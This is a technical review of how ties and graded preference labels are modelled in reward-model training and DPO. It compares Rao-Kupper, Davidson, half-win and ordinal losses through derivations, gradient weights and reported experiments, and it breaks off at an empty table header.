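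The measured gap increased across these values of $\nu$, as the formula predicts, but by much less. At a true margin of 1, the predicted biases are 0.10, 0.42 and 0.64, a sixfold increase, while the measured gap less than doubled. Perhaps most true margins were close to zero, or other errors in the two networks were much larger than the bias. The paper does not report the size of the true margins, so it is hard to tell.

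The remaining experiments used DPO on HH-RLHF, with $\beta = 0.1$. The first trained Pythia-160M, a very small language model, with the correction for one pass through the data. It measured how often the implicit reward ranked the two answers in a test pair in the same order as the label.

| $\nu$ in the correction | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary DPO) | 53.3% |
| 2 | 55.8% |
| 5 | 60.4% |
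| 10 | 59.6% |

The paper describes the gain at $\nu = 5$ as more than 10%, which is a relative improvement of about 7 percentage points. All four accuracies match multiples of 1/240 to the four decimals given, which suggests a test set of only 240 pairs. If so, the best result has 17 more correct pairs than ordinary DPO, and each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points.

It is also unclear why the correction should raise accuracy. The biased margin always has the same sign as the true one, so removing the bias would not change which answer in a pair scores higher. Any gain must come from how the altered loss changes training on limited data. If the code used the minus sign in the printed algorithm, the gain did not come from removing the bias.

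For a larger test, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with ordinary DPO and with the correction at $\nu = 5$. They then had two open language models, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2 72B, compare the answers. The corrected version won 55.8% of the comparisons that Llama judged and 53.7% of those that Qwen judged. These figures exclude ties and offensive content that the judges refused to assess.

In the last experiment, the same two models supplied tie labels for HH-RLHF. They had to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the two responses in each pair were equally good. Out of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama labelled 847 as ties and Qwen 3,553, or about 0.5% and 2%. People using Chatbot Arena called ties far more often, so the two models probably applied a much stricter standard.

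So few ties would have had little effect on training with the full dataset. Liu, Ge and Zhu therefore built smaller training sets with different shares of ties and filled the rest with randomly chosen clear pairs. They trained Pythia-2.8B on each set both with ordinary DPO and with the Rao-Kupper likelihood at $\nu = 5$, which they call TDPO. When one language model had labelled the ties, the other judged the answers.

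TDPO's win rate against DPO rose with the share of ties and was well above 50% when the training set contained only ties. With Llama's labels and Qwen as judge, TDPO beat DPO at every share of ties above 20%. It did slightly worse with Qwen's labels and Llama as judge. The paper suggests this may be because Qwen labelled too many pairs as ties.

The result with ties alone is weak evidence for the paper's conclusion that modelling ties improves the reward. In DPO every margin starts at zero, where the probability of a tie is highest. When all the pairs are tied, the Rao-Kupper loss has zero gradient there, so the policy should not change. The comparison is then between a practically unchanged TDPO model and a DPO model trained to prefer arbitrary winners. TDPO's better result shows that treating ties as clear preferences makes a model worse, but not that the TDPO model learned anything useful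 from the ties.

Liu, Ge and Zhu say the main limitation of their work is the lack of human-labelled ties. Such datasets were scarce, and collecting one would have been too expensive. They call training on real tie labels the most compelling experiment and leave it to future work.

### Reward models trained on human ties

In January 2025, Liu, Liu and colleagues presented VideoReward, a reward model for videos made from text prompts, in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*. They used twelve video generators to produce 108,000 videos and formed 182,000 pairs. Three professional annotators compared each pair on visual quality, motion quality and how well the videos matched the prompt, and could answer "tie" on each. An extra reviewer settled disagreements.

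VideoReward is built on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, and uses the Rao-Kupper likelihood with $\nu = 5$. (The paper's win formula attaches the tie parameter to the wrong one of the two rewards, so the printed probabilities don't add up to 1.) The researchers also trained a Bradley-Terry version under the same settings. On held-out pairs, the Bradley-Terry version gave many ties a sizeable reward margin, mixing them up with clear preferences. The Rao-Kupper version kept the margin close to zero for ties and wide for clear preferences.

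The paper also reports two kinds of accuracy on a separate benchmark of 26,500 pairs with human labels. Accuracy on clear pairs is how often the reward model identifies the winner. Three-way accuracy also includes ties. Evaluators count a margin below a cut-off as a predicted tie, and they choose the cut-off that gives the highest accuracy. The table shows accuracy for Bradley-Terry first and Rao-Kupper second. The share of ties comes from the three-way accuracy of the paper's random-score baseline, which is highest when every pair is called a tie.

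| Human label | Share of ties | Three-way accuracy | Accuracy on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 47% | 52.3% → 60.5% | 77.1% → 76.3% |
| Motion quality | 59% | 59.4% → 64.6% | 73.5% → 72.4% |
| Match with prompt | 37% | 53.1% → 53.6% | 71.6% → 72.1% |
| Overall quality | 42% | 61.2% → 61.5% | 72.6% → 73.4% |

Modelling ties made little difference to picking winners. This fits the theory, since the treatment of ties mainly changes the size of a margin, not its sign. Modelling ties did improve the recognition of ties, most of all for the two labels with the most ties. On motion quality, the Bradley-Terry version was barely better than calling every pair a tie. It is unclear why results on overall quality improved so little, since 42% of those pairs are also ties.

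The researchers did not train a generator on the Bradley-Terry version, so the experiment can't show whether better-placed ties lead to better videos. They also warn that VideoReward is still vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a generator scores highly while its videos get visibly worse. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on fast video generation, trains its reward model with the same likelihood and also sets the tie parameter to 5.

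Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, did train a generator on the results. Their annotators watched one video at a time and marked it as a pass or a fail, for instance on whether bodies looked deformed. A pass paired with a fail makes a clear pair, and two passes make a tie. The two videos may even come from different prompts. The researchers compared three reward models:

- Bradley-Terry on clear pairs only
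- Bradley-Terry with pairs of passes added as half a win for each side
- a model with a separate tie outcome, trained on the same pairs plus 150,000 pairs of fails labelled as ties

They then used each one to train the video generator HunyuanVideo by reinforcement learning.

| Treatment of ties | Reward model accuracy | Human fidelity | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.172 |
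| Half a win each (passes only) | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.330 |
| Separate outcome (passes and fails) | 77.8% | 0.870 | 0.069 |

Human fidelity is a benchmark score for whether people in the videos look right, and the motion score comes from VideoReward. Before this training, HunyuanVideo scored 0.843 on human fidelity and −0.098 on motion.

The model with a separate tie outcome performed poorly, but this result is hard to interpret because only that model had to treat any two failed videos as equally bad. Lian and colleagues consider such ties false, because one video may be slightly deformed and the other grotesque. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the likelihood from the effect of bad labels. The comparison between dropping ties and counting them as half wins is cleaner. Half wins again scored higher when the researchers repeated this comparison with a different reward-model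 design (0.886 against 0.867 on human fidelity).

Their explanation is that training on clear pairs alone does not limit how much scores vary among good videos. A few good videos may get very high scores for superficial features, and reinforcement learning then pushes the generator towards those features. Ties between good videos pull their scores together and reduce these extremes. Here the pull towards zero that Liu, Ge and Zhu treat as a bias appears to be useful, because the two videos in a tied pair are about equally good.

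But smaller margins are not always better. When Lian and colleagues added a penalty that trains the reward model to sort videos into passes and fails, the average margin between good and bad videos fell from 3.72 to 2.97. Accuracy hardly changed, at 78.3% compared with 78.5%, but the trained generator's motion score dropped from 0.330 to 0.115. This supports the premise of the bias analysis, that two reward models can rank answers equally well and still train a generator differently.

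Some evidence for language models comes from *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, which fitted human votes on chatbots with ties dropped, counted as half wins, and modelled. The basic Rao-Kupper model, which includes ties as an outcome, reproduced the observed wins reasonably well but was less accurate on ties. Both Bradley-Terry versions were noticeably off, and some of that error is inevitable because they have no tie outcome. In their work on graded labels, *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that including a certain proportion of ties helps reward models for text.

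The "Ties" part of *RewardBench 2* (2025) tests how language reward models score equally good answers, using prompts with several correct answers. A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. A Bradley-Terry model that drops ties gets no direct training on keeping that spread small.

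## How does DPO change when its preference model can say "tie"?

Chen and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) replace the Bradley-Terry model in the last step of DPO's derivation with the Rao-Kupper or the Davidson model, and call the results DPO-RK and DPO-D. Guo and colleagues (ICLR 2025) derive TODO the same way.

### The losses

Every training pair now carries a tie flag $t$, which is 0 for a clear pair and 1 for a tied pair. In a clear pair the winner comes first, so the margin $d$ is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The loss is still the negative log-likelihood of the verdict. For DPO-RK, with $\alpha = \log \nu$, this is

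$$\ell_{\text{RK}} = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(d - \alpha) & \text{if } t = 0 \\ -\log \sigma(d - \alpha) - \log \sigma(-d - \alpha) - \log(\nu^2 - 1) & \text{if } t = 1 \end{cases}$$

and for DPO-D

$$\ell_{\text{D}} = \begin{cases} \log\big(1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}\big) & \text{if } t = 0 \\ \log\big(1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}\big) + \tfrac{1}{2} d - \log 2\nu & \text{if } t = 1 \end{cases}$$

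TODO has the same clear-pair term as DPO-RK, $-\log \sigma(d - \alpha)$. Its tied-pair term looks different:

$$-\log \frac{e^{2\alpha} - 1}{(1 + e^{d + \alpha})(1 + e^{-d + \alpha})}$$

But $1/(1 + e^{z})$ is $\sigma(-z)$, so the reciprocals of the two factors in the denominator are $\sigma(-d-\alpha)$ and $\sigma(d-\alpha)$, and $e^{2\alpha}$ is $\nu^2$. TODO and DPO-RK are therefore the same loss with different thresholds. Chen and colleagues set $\nu = 3$, or $\alpha = 1.10$, so equally good answers tie half the time. Guo and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.5$, or $\nu = 1.65$, so they tie 24% of the time.

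### One training step

For each pair in a batch, the algorithm does the following.

1. Compute the log-probability of both answers under the policy, by adding up the log-probabilities of their tokens (the word pieces that the model reads and writes).
2. Do the same under the reference policy. The reference policy never changes, so developers can compute these numbers once before training, as Chen and colleagues did in their translation experiments.
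3. For each answer, subtract the reference log-probability from the policy's. Then subtract the second answer's result from the first's and multiply by $\beta$. This gives $d$.
4. Read the tie flag and apply the matching term of the loss.
5. Average the losses over the batch and adjust the policy to lower the average.

Only the fourth step differs from ordinary DPO, so the extra computation is negligible. The order of the answers in a tied pair doesn't matter, because swapping them turns $d$ into $-d$ and leaves the tie probability unchanged.

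Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has raised the log-probability of the first answer by 12 and lowered that of the second by 8. The margin is then $0.1 \times 20 = 2$. Under DPO-RK with $\nu = 3$, the loss on this pair is 0.34 if the flag marks it as clear and 1.40 if tied. Under DPO-D with $\nu = 1$, the losses are 0.63 and 0.93.

### How hard each pair pushes on the margin

The effect of a pair on the policy depends on the slope of its loss. Let $w(d)$ be the rate at which the loss falls as the margin rises. By the chain rule, one training step moves the policy in the direction

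$$\beta\, w(d)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_1 \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_2 \mid x)\big]$$

A positive weight $w$ makes the first answer more likely relative to the second, and a negative weight does the reverse.

The first version of Chen and colleagues' paper leaves $\beta$ out of the gradients of DPO-RK and DPO-D. Guo and colleagues include it for clear pairs but omit it for tied pairs. At the $\beta$ of 0.01 they used, their formulas as printed would give tied pairs 100 times too much weight. The omission probably affects only the printed formulas, since training software normally derives gradients from the loss automatically.

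The DPO-RK weights follow from the fact that $-\log \sigma(z)$ falls at the rate $\sigma(-z)$ as $z$ rises. The clear-pair term therefore has weight $\sigma(\alpha - d)$. The tied-pair term contains the same expression plus a copy with the sign of $d$ flipped, which acts in the opposite direction with weight $\sigma(\alpha + d)$. The tied-pair term's net weight is $\sigma(\alpha - d) - \sigma(\alpha + d)$.

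For DPO-D, differentiating the clear-pair term gives

$$w(d) = \frac{e^{-d} + \nu e^{-d/2}}{1 + e^{-d} + 2\nu e^{-d/2}}$$

and the extra $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ in the tied-pair term subtracts $\tfrac{1}{2}$ from this.

All of these weights become simpler in terms of the probabilities $W$, $L$ and $T$ that the model itself assigns to a win, a loss and a tie:

| Objective | Weight on a clear pair | Weight on a tied pair |
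|---|---|---|
| DPO, tie as half a win each | $L$ | $(L - W)/2$ |
| DPO-RK and TODO | $L + T$ | $L - W$ |
| DPO-D | $L + T/2$ | $(L - W)/2$ |

The weight on a clear pair is always positive, so these pairs raise the margin at every value of $d$. The weight on a tied pair has the opposite sign to $d$, so the pair lowers the margin when the first answer has the higher implicit reward, where $W$ exceeds $L$, and raises it when the first answer has the lower reward. The next table gives the weights for $\nu = 3$ in DPO-RK and $\nu = 1$ in DPO-D.

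| Margin $d$ | Clear: DPO | DPO-RK | DPO-D | Tied: DPO, half wins | DPO-RK | DPO-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.27 | −0.38 | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 | −0.48 | −0.94 | −0.38 |

Every margin starts at zero, so tied pairs affect training only after the clear pairs have changed the policy and moved some of the tied pairs' margins away from zero. Even then, tied pairs only counteract that drift.

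This also limits what a policy can learn from a tie. The gradient from a tie raises the log-probability of one answer and lowers that of the other with equal weight, and at a margin of zero it does neither. Two excellent answers and two terrible ones produce the same gradient if their margins are equal. This doesn't support Guo and colleagues' suggestion that their tie term lets the model learn the content and format of both answers at once.

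Clear and tied pairs can push the margin in opposite directions until it settles. Suppose that, in a group of similar pairs, the first answer wins half the time and the judges call a tie the other half. Ordinary DPO trained only on the wins would keep widening the margin as long as training continued, because no pair would narrow it. With the ties included, the margin settles at 1.10 in DPO with half-win labels, 1.27 in DPO-RK and 2.20 in DPO-D.

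### What does a tie model add to half-win labels?

Counting a tie as half a win for each answer is much simpler than changing the preference model. It needs only a soft label, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the first answer's share of the win. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) derives a gradient weight of $p - \sigma(d)$ for losses of this type, where $p$ is the label. Setting $p = 1$ gives the weight for an ordinary pair with a clear winner, and $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$ gives the half-win weight in the tables above.

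Some developers may already use half-win labels without thinking about ties. Reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), a method from Nvidia, starts from numerical scores $s_w$ and $s_l$ for the two answers. *C2-DPO* (2025) shows that RPO amounts to DPO with the soft label $\sigma(s_w - s_l)$. Two answers with the same score, like those about Ninette de Valois, get a label of $\tfrac{1}{2}$.

As $\nu$ goes to 0, the gradient of the Davidson tie term approaches that of the half-win label. The gradient comes from $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log W - \tfrac{1}{2}\log L$, and at $\nu = 0$ the win and loss probabilities $W$ and $L$ become $\sigma(d)$ and $\sigma(-d)$. The remaining part, $-\log 2\nu$, makes the loss go to infinity, but it is a constant and doesn't affect the gradient, so training in this limit proceeds exactly as with half-win labels.

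At $\nu = 1$, the value that Chen and colleagues used, the connection is closer still. Davidson's model is then equivalent to two independent Bradley-Terry comparisons at half the margin, which makes the two loss terms

$$-\log W = 2\,\big[-\log \sigma(d/2)\big]$$

$$-\log T = 2\,\big[-\tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(d/2) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log \sigma(-d/2)\big] - \log 2$$

The expressions in square brackets are the losses of ordinary DPO with half-win labels, at a margin of $d/2$. Halving $\beta$ halves the margin, so DPO-D with $\nu = 1$ is ordinary DPO with half-win labels and half the $\beta$, apart from a constant and a factor of 2 in front of the loss. This is why the margin of 2.20 in the example above is twice the 1.10 for half-win labels. The factor of 2 hardly matters with RMSProp, the optimizer that Chen and colleagues used, because RMSProp divides each gradient by a running estimate of its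 size.

For $\nu$ between 0 and 1, DPO-D behaves approximately like DPO trained on half-win labels with $\beta$ divided by $1 + \nu$. A developer could therefore get almost the same training objective by using half-win labels and tuning $\beta$.

DPO-RK differs a little more. Because a Rao-Kupper tie counts as a full win for each answer, a developer could reproduce the whole objective by subtracting the threshold $\alpha$ from the margin in ordinary DPO and listing every tied pair twice, once in each order. The duplication gives ties twice the weight they have under half-win labels. The threshold weakens their effect, at any margin, by at most 6% at Guo and colleagues' value of 0.5 and by at most 25% at $\nu = 3$. On tied pairs alone, TODO is thus very close to ordinary DPO with each tie entered as one win and one loss.

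No study of DPO seems to set out to compare half-win labels with a tie model. *OSCAR* (2026) includes both treatments among its models, but uses them to rank AI systems. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026), also about rankings, describes the half-win rule as a common heuristic and a model with explicit ties as more natural. Cho and colleagues' 2026 paper on PLC-DPO includes label-smoothed DPO among its baselines, but label smoothing softens the label of every pair, tied or not.

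The equivalence at $\nu = 1$ partly fills this gap. Chen and colleagues in effect used half-win labels when they ran DPO-D, so their comparison of DPO-D with DPO-RK also compares half-win labels with a threshold model.

Unlike half-win labels, a tie model gives the probability that judges would call a given pair a tie. Both formulas for this probability need only the margin and $\nu$, so they also apply to policies trained without the tie model. Chen and colleagues use them on policies they had trained with ordinary DPO.

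A tie model could also estimate $\nu$ from the data, which is impossible with half-win labels, but the experiments with DPO-RK, DPO-D and TODO all fix $\nu$ in advance.

### The threshold also changes training on clear pairs

Replacing Bradley-Terry changes the loss on clear pairs even if the dataset contains no ties. In DPO-RK, the winner must lead by an extra $\alpha$ to reach the same loss as in DPO. Chen and colleagues point out that, on clear pairs, this is the same as DPO with a fixed offset. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell proposed DPO with an offset (ODPO) in early 2024, but their offset normally varies from pair to pair, depending on how much better the winner is.

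The offset increases the weight on every clear pair. With $\nu = 3$, the weight is 1.5 times DPO's at the start of training, 2.4 times at a margin of 2, and approaches 3 times as the margin grows. Training therefore continues to widen margins that ordinary DPO mostly leaves alone. Guo and colleagues present the higher weight as protection against noise from narrow margins. But it applies equally to clear pairs with a wrong label, which then move the model further in the wrong direction.

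DPO-D has no offset in this sense. On clear pairs with $\nu = 1$ it is simply DPO with half the $\beta$, which gives more weight than DPO to pairs that the policy already ranks correctly and less to pairs that it ranks wrongly. One way to see why is through the gated form of Davidson's model, in which the win probability is $(1 - T)\,\sigma(d)$. The loss on a clear pair is then

$$-\log W = -\log \sigma(d) - \log(1 - T)$$

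The added term lowers the tie probability by pushing the margin further from zero, whether it is positive or negative. At a margin of 2, it adds 0.15 to DPO's weight of 0.12, and at −2, it subtracts 0.15 from DPO's weight of 0.88. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* points out that the Rao-Kupper model does not split in this way, because its threshold affects both whether a judge picks a winner and which answer the judge picks.

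An offset suits data that include ties. In the Rao-Kupper model, the offset widens the margins of clear pairs and the ties narrow them, and the two effects cancel if the model is right. Without the ties, only the widening remains. For Rao-Kupper judges with $\nu = 3$ and a true margin of 1, dropping the ties alone raises the learned margin to 1.47, and adding the offset raises it to about 2.57.

When DPO-RK or TODO beats DPO, the cause may be the offset rather than the ties. In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues compare DPO-RK trained on clear and tied pairs with DPO trained on clear pairs, so both the data and the offset change. Training DPO-RK on the clear pairs alone would separate the two effects. Guo and colleagues did train TODO on data without ties, which is fixed-offset DPO, and they report gains over DPO there too. Those gains cannot come from ties, so the fairest test of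 ties in their experiments compares TODO trained with ties to TODO trained without them.

Guo and colleagues also sketch how ODPO could handle tied pairs, by using its variable offset $\Delta$ as the threshold in the tie term. If $\Delta$ comes from the gap between two scores, it is usually zero for tied answers, which makes the tie probability zero and the loss infinite. Dropping the constant from the loss keeps it finite, but leaves ordinary DPO with the tie entered once in each order.

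### Other losses for ties

Distilled DPO, which *C2-DPO* relates to the same soft labels, replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared error. It trains the margin $d$ to match the difference between two given scores, so the loss on a pair with equal scores is $d^2$. This loss pushes the margin towards zero with weight $-2d$, which is −4 at a margin of 2 and can become arbitrarily large in size. In the other losses above, the weight on a tied pair never exceeds 1 in size. A few tied pairs with extreme margins, including pairs that a judge has wrongly labelled as tied, would therefore affect training much more under a squared error.

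PLC-DPO has a tie term but needs no tie labels. Cho and colleagues assume that each pair in an ordinary dataset is in one of three hidden states. The label may be right, it may be the wrong way round, or the pair may have no clear direction. For each state there is a loss:

$$\ell_{\text{clean}} = -\log \sigma(d), \qquad \ell_{\text{flip}} = -\log \sigma(-d), \qquad \ell_{\text{tie}} = \log\big(1 + e^{|d|}\big)$$

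The algorithm estimates the state from the policy's margin $d$. It subtracts a running average of recent margins from $d$ and divides by their running standard deviation. A high result is evidence for a correct label, a low one for a flipped label, and one near zero for a tie. The algorithm turns this evidence into three weights that add up to 1 and uses them to average the three losses. It then mixes this average with the ordinary DPO loss, giving the average more weight when one state clearly dominates. Early in training, when the margins carry little information, it uses the DPO loss alone.

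The tie loss here has a corner at a margin of zero. At a margin of 2, its weight is −0.88, somewhat stronger than DPO-RK's. At a margin of 0.01, its weight is still −0.50, while DPO-RK's is only −0.004. A tied pair whose margin is already close to zero therefore gets a large push, which may move the margin back and forth across zero. In practice, the tie-state and mixing factors make this push smaller.

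A tie in PLC-DPO also means something different from a judge's tie. Cho and colleagues count a pair as tied if the answers are similarly good or similarly bad, or if the policy's margin gives too little evidence of which answer is preferred. Because the algorithm measures margins against their running average, the evidence for a tie is strongest for a pair with an average margin. Once training has raised that average well above zero, a pair with a margin of zero looks more like one with a flipped label. This may be reasonable for finding mistakes in a dataset without tie labels, but PLC-DPO makes no use of ties that judges have recorded.

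*Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses the Rao-Kupper model outside DPO, to train a language model on moral arguments. The language model writes several arguments for each prompt, and these are compared in a tournament that allows ties. Fitting the Rao-Kupper model to the results gives each argument a strength, with a prior that keeps unbeaten arguments from getting extreme values. The strengths are corrected for length and then used as rewards for reinforcement learning. Ties affect the size of the rewards, but the training objective has no tie term. Unlike in DPO, a tie with a strong opponent can raise an argument's estimated strength, and training can then make that argument more likely.

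Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, build on the offset and leave ties out. Their data grade how strongly a judge prefers the winner. If $k$ is the grade, the main version of their loss is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\frac{d - \tau k}{q(x)}\right)$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how much extra margin each grade requires, and $q(x)$ is a scale that a small separate network estimates for each prompt. With $q = 1$ and the same grade for every pair, the loss is the clear-pair term of DPO-RK. A larger $q$ leaves the required margin unchanged but makes the loss less sensitive to deviations from it. Khorasani and colleagues note the relation to Rao and Kupper but avoid calling their loss a likelihood for graded judgements. Such a likelihood would also need boundaries between the grades and a way to handle ties.

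## What do graded labels such as "slightly better" add to a simple tie?

Some datasets record how much better one answer is than the other. In HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two preference datasets from Nvidia, annotators choose among seven grades, from −3 (significantly worse) through 0 (a tie) to +3 (significantly better).

Researchers have turned graded labels into a training loss in two main ways. One extends the Rao-Kupper model with more thresholds. The other gives each label a probability, so that "slightly better" might count as three quarters of a win.

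### More thresholds on the same scale

Statisticians often analyse rating scales with the ordered logit model, which assumes that raters perceive some quantity with logistic noise and that cut points divide the perceived values into grades. In a comparison, the quantity is the reward margin $d$, and two cut points, at $-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, give the Rao-Kupper model. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) points out this equivalence and places Davidson's model in the adjacent-categories family instead.

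Five grades need four cut points, at $\pm\alpha_1$ and $\pm\alpha_2$ with $\alpha_1 < \alpha_2$:

$$\begin{aligned}
P(\text{better}) &= \sigma(d - \alpha_2) \\
P(\text{slightly better}) &= \sigma(d - \alpha_1) - \sigma(d - \alpha_2) \\
P(\text{tie}) &= \sigma(d + \alpha_1) - \sigma(d - \alpha_1) \\
P(\text{slightly worse}) &= \sigma(d + \alpha_2) - \sigma(d + \alpha_1) \\
P(\text{worse}) &= \sigma(-d - \alpha_2)
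\end{aligned}$$

The loss on a pair is the negative log probability of its label. Merging "better" with "slightly better", and "worse" with "slightly worse", reduces the model to the Rao-Kupper model with threshold $\alpha_1$.

Suppose the cut points are $\pm 0.5$ and $\pm 2$, and the current margin is 1. For each label, the next table shows its probability, the loss if a judge gives it, and the weight with which that loss pushes the margin up or down.

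| Label | Probability | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better | 0.269 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.354 | 1.04 | 0.11 |
| Tie | 0.195 | 1.63 | −0.44 |
| Slightly worse | 0.135 | 2.00 | −0.77 |
| Worse | 0.047 | 3.05 | −0.95 |

The weight is the total probability of all lower grades minus the total probability of all higher grades. For "slightly better", this is 0.377 − 0.269. The weights $L + T$ and $L - W$ in DPO-RK are special cases of this rule.

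"Slightly better" pushes the margin towards the middle of its interval, which is 1.25 here. At a margin of 3 its weight is −0.66, so the label narrows the margin even though it marks the first answer as better. In the Rao-Kupper model, every win widens the margin and only ties can narrow it this way. With five grades, only the two outermost labels push the margin outwards however large it already is.

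The benefit of a finer scale depends on how far apart the answers are. The next table shows the Fisher information about the margin in a single judgement, assuming judges follow the model with these known cut points.

| True margin | Winner only | With a tie option | Five grades | Exact perceived difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.293 | 0.316 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.248 | 0.309 | 0.333 |
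| 3 | 0.045 | 0.070 | 0.201 | 0.333 |

Graded labels matter much more when two answers are very unequal in quality than when they are nearly equal, because a tie option already provides most of the possible gain for close answers. At a margin of 3, nearly every judge picks the same winner, so their choice alone is little evidence of the size of the gap, and five grades provide almost three times as much information as three.

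### Learning the cut points from data

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, train reward models with this loss and learn the cut points together with the rewards. They use six cut points for seven grades, and the interval between the middle two corresponds to a tie.

Learning the rewards and cut points together creates a problem of scale. If every training pair lies in its correct interval, multiplying all rewards and cut points by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. Afsharrad and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the squared cut points. In their runs without the penalty, the cut points grew throughout training.

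They compared the method with three simpler ways to use grades:

- a fixed margin, as in Llama 2, with the loss $-\log\sigma(d - m)$ and a larger $m$ for stronger preferences
- a scaled loss, which multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3
- soft labels, which treat each grade as a win probability, such as 0.65 for the weakest preference and 0.95 for the strongest

With a fixed margin, training on a "slightly better" label never narrows the gap between the two responses' scores. The loss uses the probability of this grade or any higher one, so no upper cut point limits the gap. The scaled loss doesn't limit it either.

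The researchers trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as reward models, separately on HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and tested how often they ranked the better answer first. These are the averages over the six combinations of model and dataset.

| Use of the grades | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned cut points | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Scaled loss | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Fixed margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
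| Soft labels | 73.8% | 59.9% |

Learned cut points score higher on average, but they had the best score in only 7 of the 12 comparisons. All runs used a single random seed, and another experiment in the paper suggests that chance affects the scores. The researchers moved a growing share of the labels up or down one grade at random. The RewardBench average was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.8% with three quarters of them shifted, and 84.6% with all of them shifted. Differences of two or three points between individual runs may therefore be due to chance.

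In the fully shifted run, every true tie received a slight-preference label in a random direction, and every pair labeled "tie" was really a slight preference. Ranking accuracy did not fall, but replacing all labels with random ones reduced it to 53.2%. Results on ranking benchmarks seem to depend much more on the general direction and strength of the labels than on which close pairs are labeled as ties.

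Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the model with learned cut points made much smaller mistakes. When it ranked a RewardBench pair wrongly, the wrong answer led by 0.50 on average, compared with 3.83 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model. But the penalty on the cut points also keeps the rewards small, so the two models' rewards are on different scales. Dividing each error by the model's typical margin would have made the comparison fairer. The number of errors does not depend on scale, and it fell from 433 to 282.

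Learned cut points also let a reward model predict the grade. On 448 test pairs from HelpSteer2, the model predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. Adding cut points to a reward model after training worked much worse, predicting the exact grade at most 16.1% of the time. The researchers had fitted those cut points to margins on the training pairs, where reward models tend to produce larger margins than on new pairs. Fitting them to held-out pairs might have closed part of the gap.

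One of the two weaker variants learned the positive and negative cut points separately. It lost to the symmetric version in 10 of 12 comparisons, which is unsurprising if the order of the two answers is arbitrary. If judges favour whichever answer comes first, a single intercept added to the margin can account for this, as *Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (2024) describes.

The other variant adds a separate penalty for each cut point on the wrong side of the margin. Its printed formula contains an error that gives "slightly better" the same loss as a tie. If the code had the same error, that would help explain the weaker results.

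### Labels as probabilities

Liu, Pan and colleagues, in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, keep the Bradley-Terry model and change only the label. Each grade becomes a number $Z$ between 0 and 1, which enters the loss as a soft target:

$$-Z \log \sigma(d) - (1 - Z) \log \sigma(-d)$$

The label $Z$ is 1 if the first answer is better and 0 if it is worse. Swapping the two answers turns $Z$ into $1 - Z$ but leaves a tie unchanged, so a tie must be 0.5, which is the half-win label again. For "slightly better", the paper suggests 0.75, which pushes the margin towards $\log(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.10$.

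The method assumes that, for every pair, the average label equals the share of the population that prefers the first answer. If 80% prefer it and the labels are "better", "tie" and "worse", then either 60% "better" and 40% "tie" or 80% "better" and 20% "worse" would fit. Liu, Pan and colleagues call this assumption the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's 1907 report that 787 guesses at the weight of an ox averaged within a pound of the truth. They propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer.

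This is a lot to expect of annotators, because strength of preference and agreement are different things. For example, if two answers are identical except for a typo in one, everyone may agree that the other is slightly better. Then 100% of annotators prefer it, but the average label is 0.75.

The assumption would also fail if judges used cut points to choose labels. In the example above, with a true margin of 1 and "slightly better" counted as 0.75, the five labels average 0.665, so a Bradley-Terry model trained on them learns a margin of 0.69. With a true margin of 3, it learns 2.25. As with ties split at random, this is mostly a change of scale.

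If the assumption holds, finer labels should help a reward model generalise. The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a tighter bound on the gap between training error and error on new data. A graded label can be turned into a binary one by tossing a weighted coin, so that 0.75 becomes 1 three times out of four, but this adds noise and no information. Because the loss is linear in the label $Z$, Jensen's inequality shows that the complexity with graded labels is never higher than with binary ones. The theorem compares datasets with the same number of pairs and doesn't quantify the benefit.

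To measure the benefit, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B as reward models on about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, a public preference dataset. The graded labels came from a much larger reward model, with 27 billion parameters, rather than people. This model scored both answers in each pair, and the researchers converted the difference into a probability, which they call the oracle. They drew binary, three-level and five-level labels from this probability, with 0.2 and 0.8 as the intermediate values on the five-level scale. The table gives average accuracy over five runs on 1,024 held-out pairs and on RewardBench, which served as out-of-distribution data.

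| Labels | Llama: held-out | RewardBench | Gemma: held-out | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
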